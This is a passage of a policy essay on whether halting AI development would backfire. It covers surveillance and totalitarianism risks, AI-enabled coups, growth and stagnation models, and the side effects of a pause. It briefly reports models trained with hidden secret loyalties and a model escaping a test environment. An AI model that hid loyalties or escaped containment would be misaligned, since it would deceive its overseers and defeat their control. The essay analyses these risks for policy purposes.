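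*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argues that governments are unlikely ever to establish a global pause that works, and that the global government needed to enforce one would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. These objections weaken each other. If there is a 10% chance that campaigners get a lasting global ban, and a 5% chance that such a ban ends in permanent tyranny, the campaign adds half a percentage point of risk, not five. A ban that collapses early has other drawbacks, but it doesn't leave a world government behind.

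Critics in the discussion under Barnett's essay argued that even if a permanent ban required totalitarian rule, people and governments would almost certainly give up the ban first. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states had enormous influence in the twentieth century. This shows that many governments would be willing to watch their own citizens, but they might still refuse to submit to a world authority, and autocrats have particular reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

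### Fear of catastrophe as a route to power

The idea of worldwide surveillance as protection comes from a broader argument in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial and some harmful, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people today, enough to destroy most large cities.

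The hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world where:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law
- no institution can reliably solve the most serious conflicts of interest between states
- people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

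Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

To protect against easily made bombs, states would need to catch people while they were still preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

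Bostrom's paper reaches no overall verdict, though people often take it as a recommendation. He warns that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try a better system, and describes surveillance held in reserve for an emergency as "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could lower the risk of tyranny if it replaced a hurried one begun in a crisis.

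The hypothesis matters for a ban on AI only if a few people could eventually make dangerous AI with ordinary equipment. But other technologies could also make the world vulnerable in this way. Cheap bioweapons would create the same pressure for surveillance whether or not governments banned advanced AI, so critics of a ban should count only the extra surveillance that the ban itself requires.

Other writers reject global government as a remedy even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that empowering a global government would probably raise existential risk overall. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people could not flee a global tyranny, and doubts that the world's major problems require a global government.

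In lectures, essays and interviews since 2024, Thiel has described a political route to totalitarian rule using the Christian figure of the Antichrist, a ruler who takes over the world at the end of history. Older stories don't explain well how one person could do that. Thiel suggests that the ruler would talk constantly about catastrophe, whether from nuclear war, climate change or AI, and offer peace and safety in return for control. Frightened people would then help bring a one-world state to power, and it would stop science to keep them safe. Unlike Barnett's argument, this one doesn't depend on the cost of training, because fear could bring such a state to power whether or not the danger was real.

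Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan described a secular version, which he called particularly scary, in which exaggerated fears of doom could become the rationale for a world government that then turned totalitarian. In his view, fascism and communism both gained power by persuading people that a grave danger demanded great sacrifices.

Those movements took over countries, though, and no one has yet united the world this way. After 1945 the fear of nuclear war was intense and well founded, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, previously a well-known pacifist, argued for threatening Moscow with a nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. No world government followed; the rivalry between the great powers proved stronger than their shared fear. This is only one case, but it closely matches what Thiel fears, and the same rivalry would hinder a world state founded on fear of AI.

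The columnist Ross Douthat raised another difficulty with Thiel's position when he interviewed Thiel for the New York Times in June 2025. He pointed out that Thiel invests in AI, military technology and Palantir, whose software helps governments analyse data, and that a ruler who wanted to stop progress might happily keep those tools. Thiel said he didn't think he was helping such a ruler. But Douthat's point applies to any ban. The draft treaty lets existing models keep running, and some of them can already read messages and analyse video on a large scale, so banning more capable AI wouldn't take these tools away from a repressive government.

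### Caplan's estimates

Caplan is one of the few people to have put numbers on this danger. He estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also estimated this chance under several conditions, and 80,000 Hours quotes those estimates.

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
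| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Spread evenly over the thousand years, a 5% risk is about 0.5% a century. Caplan doesn't treat this as an emergency. He wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea that campaigns against global dangers could end in totalitarianism.

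The number of countries matters far more than anything else in the table. Caplan's figures also imply at most about a 20% chance of a single world state, since a higher chance would push the total risk above 5%. If a ban raised that chance by four percentage points, it would add about one point to the danger of lasting totalitarian rule.

This calculation probably overstates the effect of a ban. Caplan's 25% includes the possibility that a single world government arises because a totalitarian state conquers every other country. A world that united by agreement might be less dangerous. A treaty between independent countries, even one with intrusive inspections, also leaves the number of countries unchanged, so on Caplan's figures it increases the risk only if it leads to political union.

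History offers weak evidence about how likely such a union is. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) measures the "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight than small ones. This number has fallen exponentially for 5,000 years. If the trend continued, there would be a single world state by about the year 3700 measured by area, or 5000 by population. Both dates are well after the end of Caplan's thousand-year window. But extrapolating the trend leaves out the possibility that a new technology gives one country a sudden advantage, or that a treaty gives all countries a reason to merge.

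### Why a ban might not need a police state

Governments have banned dangerous technologies before without creating a tyranny. Countries that admit nuclear and chemical-weapons inspectors have kept their independence and their own political systems. But those treaties are easier to enforce than a ban on advanced AI would be, because they cover materials that few people can produce and hardly anyone wants. No treaty has yet required monitoring a technology in private homes.

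A ban on AI wouldn't have to either, as long as dangerous training needs specialised chips. Most people own far too few chips to fall under the draft treaty's registration rule and would never meet an inspector. Barnett argues that this can't last, because the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, progress at that rate would cancel the increase within about ten years. But chips improved that fast because companies and consumers kept buying them. Such a price increase would drive away many of those customers and remove much of the money for improving chips.

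The draft's restrictions on research are harder to reconcile with a free society. They affect few people at first, but they limit what those people may study and publish. America's secrecy rules for nuclear weapons haven't turned the country into a police state, but far more people can engineer software than can design bombs, and the restrictions would cover more people as more became able to do the forbidden work.

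Some opponents of the police-state argument add that a police state isn't a good way to make a ban last. An institution survives for centuries only if each generation persuades the next to keep it, and this includes a police state, whose officers and officials have to go on believing in it. The Soviet Union fell soon after many of its leaders stopped believing in it. A rule that people accept, like the current rules against cloning humans, may last longer with much less force.

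This is a good reply to the claim that only a police state could maintain a ban for a thousand years. It is weaker if training becomes very cheap. If 99.9% of people respected the ban, about eight million would not. Few of them could train an AI system today, but if millions could do it on a home computer, general acceptance would no longer be enough to maintain the ban. The reply also depends on rulers needing people to carry out their orders, and advanced AI could remove that need.

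### How AI could make the same rule possible

Totalitarian rulers have had to worry about foreign enemies, rebellion at home and their own deaths. 80,000 Hours describes how advanced AI could help them with all three. A state with much better AI than its rivals might conquer them or threaten them into obedience. It could also use AI to watch everyone and identify opponents before they organised. The ruler could instruct an AI system to go on enforcing the same policies after his death. Unlike human successors, who change their minds, the system could keep many copies of its goals and correct any that changed.

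Automated surveillance removes an old limit on secret police, the need for people to read letters and listen to calls. Autonomous weapons remove an even more important limit, rulers' need for soldiers who are willing to fire on crowds. Soldiers sometimes refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

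*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a country. The head of a state or company could replace staff who might object with AI systems that obey one person. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while governments and armies adopted the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, build weapons and break into other computers. As safeguards, the report proposes AI systems that refuse to help with coups, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several institutions to the best models. Davidson also discusses the danger in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

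In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists similar tools: swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance that reads everyone's communications, personalised propaganda, and AI advisers that plan a state's strategy. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because it combines strong AI with an existing surveillance state. He also warns that democratic governments could turn these tools on their own people, and that AI companies are a danger too. He admits that the warning about AI companies is awkward for him to give, but it is more credible because it invites closer scrutiny of his own company.

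A coup in one country wouldn't be enough to secure permanent rule over the world. The plotters would face other nuclear powers, and Fearon's argument that a lead in AI wouldn't make it safe to invade such a power applies to them too. The rest of the world would also have strong reasons to resist. 80,000 Hours thinks a totalitarian regime is more likely to entrench itself in one large country than worldwide, which could oppress hundreds of millions of people indefinitely without ending everyone else's prospects. Technology also helps people resist, for example through encrypted messages, and Ord thinks the balance between control and freedom could stay even or shift towards freedom.

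80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 0.3% chance that permanent totalitarian rule will arise in the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology, AI in particular, makes such rule possible, a 25% chance that someone attempts it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. *David Althaus's Shortform* reports that Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, had earlier arrived at about 1 in 30,000, though Althaus thought the risk considerably higher. The current figure is roughly ninety times the earlier one, and such a large revision by the same author, on little new evidence, shows how uncertain the number is. It is also sensitive to the last factor, since raising the chance of success from 5% to 25% would raise the total to about 1.6%.

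A halt would lower this risk by making the technology less likely to exist. If a ban cut that probability from 25% to 5%, the total risk would fall from 0.3% to about 0.06%. Barnett acknowledges a decent argument that governments should prevent AI because it enables totalitarianism, but he adds that building a totalitarian state to do so would be self-defeating.

Other kinds of halt could increase the danger. If democracies stopped and China didn't, the government Amodei fears most might get advanced AI first. If a moratorium exempted the military, a small group of officials could gain exclusive access to the best systems, one of the conditions Davidson and colleagues warn about.

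### How cheap training changes the balance

Both paths can lead to the same kind of regime, and which is more likely to do so depends above all on how cheap it becomes to train dangerous AI. The table below illustrates this. It assumes that a ban needs universal surveillance only if training becomes cheap, and that governments would then either accept that surveillance under a single world authority or abandon the ban. It also uses Caplan's estimate of a 25% chance of lasting totalitarian rule under a single authority.

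| Chance that training becomes cheap enough | Governments choose surveillance 5% of the time | 20% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 11.3% |

If training almost certainly stays expensive, as in the top row, the danger from a ban is similar to the 0.3% that 80,000 Hours gives for the path through AI. If training is very likely to become cheap and there is an even chance that governments choose surveillance, the ban is far more dangerous. The table overstates the risk for the next century because Caplan's 25% covers a thousand years. It also uses the same risk for every world authority, although one with narrow powers and several independent overseers should be safer than a single ruler.

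Barnett and the defenders of a ban mostly disagree about the rows, which depend on how fast training methods and chips would improve once they were illegal. Barnett and his critics in the discussion disagree about the columns. On that question history supports the critics, since governments have often let agreements lapse and have never given up their sovereignty to save one. But no earlier agreement was meant to prevent human extinction, and governments that believed in that danger might accept much more.

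The danger also depends on how long the halt lasts. A two-year pause would end long before training became so cheap that enforcing a halt required universal surveillance, so it would add almost nothing to the danger unless it became permanent.

Cheap training also complicates the path through AI. When many organisations can build advanced AI, it is harder for any one of them to gain the exclusive access that a coup requires, but a ban is also harder to enforce and governments have more reason to watch everyone. The most dangerous combination would be a government that builds a worldwide surveillance system to enforce a ban, then secretly develops advanced AI itself. It would already know what every potential rival was doing, and nobody else would have comparable AI to resist it with. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors watch each other's data centres, which offers some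 protection as long as neither country controls both groups of inspectors.

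## Estimating the cost and danger of stagnation

A world that avoids both war and tyranny might still stagnate without advanced AI. People who warn of this often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that growth would be slower without advanced AI, which is probably true, but slower growth still makes people richer. The second is that growth would eventually stop, which would take a century or more. The third is that a society without growth would collapse or start fighting over what it has. That would itself be a catastrophe, but this claim has the least evidence behind it.

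### What a halt would do to growth

US growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2023) uses 10% a year as a generous guess at growth with advanced AI. Over thirty years, 2% growth makes people 1.8 times as rich and 10% growth makes them 17 times as rich. A permanent ban would give up that difference, while a two-year pause would only delay the start of the faster growth.

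Companies could keep running existing AI models during a halt to development, as even the draft treaty for a global ban allows. These models could go on raising output for years as companies learn to use them. Growth may even slow at first while companies reorganise around a new technology, much as it did with electricity, according to work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that Jones cites. Programming may be at this stage now. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). During a halt, companies could keep working on whatever holds releases back. But the same figures would also fit if the other steps in releasing software never get much faster.

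National statistics so far show heavy spending on AI more clearly than gains from it. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) links the upward revision partly to investment in AI. However, output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). An abrupt halt to AI development could therefore cause a recession by cutting investment, even if it reduced productivity only slightly.

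Peter Thiel expects less from AI than many of its developers do. New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes him as guessing that AI is roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, which he thinks added perhaps one percentage point to yearly growth for 10 to 15 years. An extra point for that long would make an economy 10% to 16% larger than it would otherwise be. If his guess is right, halting AI would reduce growth far less than people fear, but AI has improved a great deal since he said this, so the guess may be too low.

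### Fewer people and harder ideas

Growth could stop if each new idea were harder to find than the last while the number of people looking for ideas kept falling. Jones models this case in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, but United Nations figures from 2019 put the average at 1.7 in rich countries and in China, and at 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

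In the model, income per person depends on the stock of ideas, A, and the stock grows at a rate proportional to N / A^β, where N is the number of people and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Case studies by Bloom and colleagues suggest that β is about 3, so doubling the stock makes the next 1% improvement eight times as hard. A growing population can overcome this. Even a constant one goes on getting richer without limit, though more and more slowly. If the population shrinks by a fraction η each year, living standards level off at

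y* = y₀ × (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

where y₀ is today's income per person and g is today's growth rate. If g and η are both 1%, y* is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times today's income. Other estimates of the same quantities give up to 1.9 times, and if ideas never got harder to find, the figure would be 2.7. The stock of ideas takes roughly 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level, or about 250 years in the most favourable case.

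In this model, growth stops when people are considerably richer than they are now. The economist Sam Kortum (2022), discussing Jones's paper at the Hoover Institution, found it wistful to imagine the last million people on Earth, but added, "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us". If the population shrank by 1% a year, it would take about 900 years to fall from eight billion to a million. On the impersonal view, the loss of so many future people could matter far more than the lost income.

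Advanced AI would remove the limit, because machines could produce ideas themselves and research would no longer depend on the number of people. Existing AI models would only raise the limit. If they permanently doubled researchers' output, final income under the formula would be 1.9 times today's instead of 1.6 times.

The population may also stop shrinking for other reasons. Jones mentions that groups with large families could come to make up more of the population. Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, for example, have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Governments could encourage larger families too, though in one version of the model even a planner who wants the best for everyone gets stuck with a declining population if they wait too long. Because all of this happens over generations, it counts against a ban that lasts for centuries but hardly at all against a pause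 of a few years.

### Whether a society without growth falls apart

Thiel fears that society "unravels" without faster progress. He defines the middle class as the people who expect their children to do better than themselves, so if they lose that expectation, the middle class disappears, and people may rebel. He also says that Western institutions all depend on growth and may not work without it.

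Public budgets are an example of this dependence. Leaving inflation aside, if the economy grows by 2% a year, a government whose debt equals a year's national output can borrow another 2% of output every year without its debt growing faster than the economy. If growth stops, the government has to raise taxes or cut spending by that amount. Voters would dislike this, and groups that used to share the gains would have to fight over a fixed total, but many governments have survived larger cuts.

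Thiel thinks that progress outside computing has been slow since about 1970. If so, Western countries have already had half a century of the condition he fears, and they are still rich and mostly democratic, which makes collapse look less likely. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) disputes that there was a stagnation, since small advances can combine into large changes. If it is right, Thiel's case is weaker for a different reason, because he has no example of what stagnation does.

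Japan is a better test of whether slow growth is dangerous. Its economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s and its population is falling, yet it remains peaceful and stable. Sudden slumps are more dangerous. German democracy fell in 1933 after one of the worst depressions in modern history. A halt to AI development that caused a severe recession would carry some of that danger, but slow growth on its own doesn't seem to.

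Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* recounts that the philosopher William MacAskill expects stagnation for the same reasons as Jones, but he worries more about its effect on people's values. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) quotes MacAskill as arguing that a stagnant world would have less economic reason to value critical thinking and science, and that values favouring "hierarchy and conformity" would spread instead. One of his examples is the Islamic Golden Age, which may have ended because a hostile religious ideology helped political elites entrench their power. In that example, though, the change in values came first and stopped the science, so it is better evidence that stagnation and intolerance go together than that slow growth makes people intolerant.

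Before about 1750 most societies had little economic growth, but some of them lasted for centuries, and few were free. This suggests that a permanently stagnant world would be more likely to become rigid and unequal than to collapse, which adds a little to the danger of lock-in.

### The time of perils

Stagnation could also be dangerous even if society holds together. In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill compares humanity to a climber without a rope who will eventually fall if they stop partway up instead of continuing to the top. If technology stopped advancing now, the dangers from nuclear weapons and ways to engineer pathogens would remain, and nobody would develop better defences. This is the "time of perils" in Aschenbrenner's model, an idea also found in the work of Carl Sagan, the philosopher Derek Parfit and Ord.

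A small risk that never ends can do more harm than a larger, temporary one. The table gives the chance of surviving the next thousand years on several paths.

| Path | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Stagnation, with a risk of 0.1% a year throughout | 37% |
| Progress, with 0.2% a year for 100 years and none afterwards | 82% |
| The same, but with 0.05% a year afterwards | 52% |
| The same, but with 0.1% a year afterwards | 33% |
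| Stagnation for 10 years at 0.1%, then 0.2% for 100 years and none afterwards | 81% |
| Stagnation for 100 years at 0.1%, then 0.2% for 100 years and none afterwards | 74% |

In the second row, progress does much better than permanent stagnation, but stagnation is safer for the first 200 years. If the risk after the dangerous century stays above about 0.09% a year, permanent stagnation is better even over the full thousand years.

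If building advanced AI were the only way out of the dangerous period, then by the figures in the first two rows, people could accept a one-off AI risk of up to 55% and still be likelier to survive than under permanent stagnation. But medicine, disease monitoring and arms control can make the world safer too, and they could continue under a ban on more capable AI. People can also build AI later. In the table, ten years of complete stagnation lower the chance of survival by only 0.8 percentage points, and a ten-year halt to AI alone should lower it by less.

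### When faster growth makes survival more likely

The arithmetic above assumes that the danger will fall. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers a reason to expect this, which is that safety is a luxury that people spend more on as they get richer. The paper develops Aschenbrenner's earlier model, which Bostrom cites.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model that has no safety spending. Each level of technology carries a yearly risk of catastrophe, and humanity passes through the levels in order. The chance of survival is e^(−X), where X is the risk added up over all future time. Moving faster along the same path lowers X because humanity spends less time at each level. But if the risk never drops towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. In this model, then, moving faster never lowers the chance of survival. Trammell and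 Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and a world that kept replaying the century would presumably destroy itself eventually.

They then add a planner who decides how much of its possible consumption society gives up for safety. If A is the level of technology and x the share of possible output that people consume, then consumption is Ax and the yearly risk is

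δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant, α measures how much the danger rises as technology improves, and β measures how much restraint reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and put all further growth into safety would become steadily safer. If β were smaller than α, the society could survive only by giving up consumption altogether.

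While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises with technology. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so the planner spends a growing share of output on safety, and the risk peaks and falls. *Securing posterity*, in Works in Progress, describes the same pattern in rich societies, which sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers some evidence for this, pointing to the rising share of spending that goes to health and the growth of research on alternative energy. Spending on existential risk is far smaller. Ord put it at about $100 million a year in 2020, although Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out most of what counts, such as the cost of regulation.

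Long-run survival also requires the value of extra consumption to fall fast enough as people get richer. Economists measure how fast it falls with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and if it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people always value extra consumption too much to spend enough on safety.

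In an illustrative simulation with γ at 1.5, risk starts at 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-run survival. Instantly advancing all technology by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same calculation, halting all technological progress for two years would lower it by about 0.13 points, much less than the 1.9 points by which a two-year pause reduced AI risk in the earlier worked example.

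Faster growth can lower the chance of survival when these conditions fail, and several of the failures are plausible for AI.

The most relevant case is a safety measure that improves with time at a rate growth can't change. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the yearly risk is A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk X over all future time is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and humanity is certain to perish. Research on controlling AI may be partly like this, since some of it takes years however rich the world is.

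The risk may also come from developing a technology more than from having it. Suppose developing twice as fast multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ but halves the time it lasts. The total danger is then the same at any speed if ζ is 1, but doubles when the speed doubles if ζ is 2. In Jones's models of risky technology, ζ is effectively 1, so going faster doesn't change the total danger, but stopping for good before the most dangerous step reduces it. A planner who responds by spending more on safety can make faster growth safer even at higher values of ζ, but only if that spending protects against several dangers at once, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does.

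The model also assumes a planner, but real governments compete with one another. One commenter on Aschenbrenner's original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that countries spend on dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that this fear doesn't fade as they get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if AI systems' values become fixed before people recognise the danger, the extra safety spending may come too late. Another critic, in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, argues that if the risk is low now but would become very high before it fell, stopping might be better than continuing. The model implies that a stagnant world perishes eventually, but at a risk of 0.01% a year, that would take about 10,000 years on average.

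The December 2025 version of the paper finds that the safest rate of growth for technology as a whole is usually above zero and may easily be high. Readers have taken the paper as a general argument for speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, concludes that pausing "merely increases exposure time" when danger already exists. But in the passage it quotes, faster growth raises the danger of developing new technology if that danger rises more than in proportion to speed. Nor does the finding about technology as a whole imply that every technology should advance at the same rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that holding back pathogen engineering while supporting vaccines could reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also accept risk-reduction measures that are well targeted and slow general progress only a little. A halt to the most capable AI would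 be well targeted, but how much it slowed general progress would depend on how much other research relies on better AI.

### How much risk growth is worth

Even if faster growth doesn't improve safety, it makes people better off, and someone might accept a small chance of extinction in return. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024) calculates how large that chance could be.

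Jones first imagines a planner who can run a powerful AI for as many years as they like. Each year raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. The planner should continue as long as

g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists value a year of life at around $250,000, so v is about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the expected loss is worth 6% of a year's consumption and the planner goes ahead. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12% and the planner never starts.

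As people get richer, v rises, and with δ at 1% the planner stops using the AI when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity faces a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, during which consumption rises by 57% and the chance of extinction is 4%.

Poorer people would accept more danger because extra consumption matters more to them. If γ is 2 and δ is 2%, the average American would refuse to run the AI at all, but anyone who consumes less than about 86% of the American average, which includes most of the world, would want to start running it.

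Jones's second model is closer to the choice under debate. In it, advanced AI carries a single risk at launch, and if it goes well, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. Jones also considers an AI that immediately makes consumption unlimited, and one that halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest AI risk the planner would accept.

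| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited consumption is worth so little when γ is 2 because wellbeing then has a ceiling, and the average American is already at six-sevenths of it. Unlimited wealth could add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would deliver half of that anyway, once the planner discounts the future. That leaves one-fourteenth, or 7.1%. Economists mostly use values of γ above 1, and Jones finds it unappealing that a planner with a γ of 1 or less would risk almost certain extinction for unlimited wealth.

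Longer lives have no such ceiling, which is why they raise the acceptable risk so much. They also make the result depend heavily on how much the planner cares about the future. If the planner discounts the future much less, with a γ of 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI does nothing for health. When AI halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%, because the planner then counts the longer lives of all future generations. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than the table allows.

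Jones assumes that growth continues at 2% without advanced AI. Someone who expects stagnation should accept more risk, and someone who expects existing models to speed up growth should accept less. The next table extends the calculation to these cases, with 10% growth from advanced AI and no effect on health.

| γ | 3% growth without advanced AI | 2% | 1% | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 31% | 35% | 40% | 44% |
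| 2 | 3.4% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3.2% | 7.0% |

The median AI researcher's 5% estimate of AI risk is almost exactly at the limit when γ is 2 and growth would otherwise continue at 2%. If growth would otherwise stop immediately and permanently, the same estimate is well within the limit. So it matters a great deal whether "stagnation" means slow growth or no growth. Jones's work on population suggests growth would take many decades to fade.

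All these figures compare launching advanced AI now with never launching it. A pause gives up less, because most of the benefits still arrive. If γ is 2, delaying the faster growth by two years does about as much harm as a 0.4-point increase in the chance of extinction, or 1.3 points if advanced AI would also have halved the death rate. If γ is close to 1 and health doesn't change, the harm is equivalent to about 1.4 points. The two-year pause in the earlier example reduced AI risk by 1.9 points, so it would do more good than harm in all three cases, though not by much in the last two. Jones leaves out the possibility that safety improves during a delay. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, the best choice in some settings was to wait before using the AI.

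## Checking what else a halt would do

Some side effects of a halt could increase the risk that its supporters want to reduce. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The table groups them by when they would occur and adds a fifteenth, Belrose's concern about safety researchers. Bostrom gives no warning signs, so those in the last column are suggestions.

| When | What could go wrong | Halts most at risk | Sign that it is happening |
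|---|---|---|---|
| During the halt | Work moves to less careful developers | Halts by one company or country; loosely enforced bans | Researchers and chip orders go abroad |
| | Work moves into the military | National halts that exempt security agencies | Defence agencies take over staff and data centres |
| | Safety researchers lack current models | Early halts; bans that cover research | Safety papers keep testing the same old models |
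| | Rules produce paperwork instead of safety | Regulatory pauses | Every model passes |
| | Recession makes politics more hostile | Abrupt, long halts | Companies cancel data centres |
| | Other dangers continue | All, in proportion to length | Attacks using existing AI increase |
| | Countries accuse each other of cheating | International agreements | A country refuses inspections |
| | Enforcement leads to tyranny | Long global bans | Inspectors start checking home computers |
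| At the end | Capability jumps | Halts that stop training but not chipmaking or research | Chip stocks grow while the limit stays fixed |
| After a failure or false start | An early halt looks pointless | Simple pauses | Public support falls once it ends |
| | Ignored warnings discredit those who gave them | Campaigns that achieve nothing | Opponents quote old predictions |
| | Governments race harder | Campaigns that stress AI's power | Officials cite the warnings in military budgets |
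| | Some campaigners turn to violence | Mass campaigns | Threats against AI staff |
| | The industry closes ranks | Campaigns against companies | Companies cut safety teams |
| Never | The halt becomes permanent | Global bans without an end date | Governments renew it without reviewing the evidence |

Some advocates of a pause object that secret programmes and military exemptions are only ways for a halt to fail. They are right, but anyone proposing a halt has to allow for failure. Careless companies and military programmes also exist without a halt, so only the harm a halt adds counts against it.

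### While a halt lasts

Work moves elsewhere when only some developers stop. Belrose expected in 2023 that the researchers least concerned about safety would be the first to join companies in countries without a pause, and that remote work would let them do so without moving. Illegal laboratories could rent computing power abroad, and governments outside the pause could subsidise AI to get ahead.

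How much this matters depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Carlsmith calculates that if methods keep improving roughly threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. A six-month halt therefore gives small developers little time to catch up, but a company's close rivals could overtake it. The best protection is to include every developer near the front in the halt.

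Military exemptions are easier to prevent, because they have to be written into the law. A government can apply the same limits to its armed forces, though rivals will believe this only if they can check. Restrictions that cover only the release of new models cause a similar problem. Commenters on *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a mid-2026 post by Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, discussed a US government request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6. One called a pause in releases without a pause in development "in many ways worse than useless". Another thought it roughly neutral for safety, since it slightly weakens the incentive to build new models but greatly reduces outside scrutiny of unreleased ones.

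Belrose's main objection to a pause was that it would damage safety research. Engineers make a complex system safe by watching how it behaves, correcting it and trying again. If they can't train stronger models, they can only do this on old ones. Belrose also considered safety and capability research almost inseparable, so a regulator who wanted to stop capability research would have to examine and delay safety research too.

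This was a strong argument in 2023. The best model was GPT-4, and Belrose thought it was already about as well aligned as it could be, which left little to learn from it. Researchers now have much more capable models, with failures worth studying, such as the escape from OpenAI's test environment in July. If a halt today let researchers use those models, they would have years of work to do.

During a halt, safety researchers would still lack the system that matters most, a finished AGI. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have one to examine, and then slower but still rapid for about a year. This supports the case for a surgical pause, but a finished AGI is also the most dangerous system to have.

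Badly written rules can slow useful products and keep safety staff busy with forms without reducing the real danger. Carlsmith would instead regulate AI more like commercial flight or nuclear power. Before each risky step, a company would have to make a detailed case that the step is safe, and a neutral body would have to accept it. This would be much stricter than current law, but its value would depend on whether the evaluators could recognise a flawed case.

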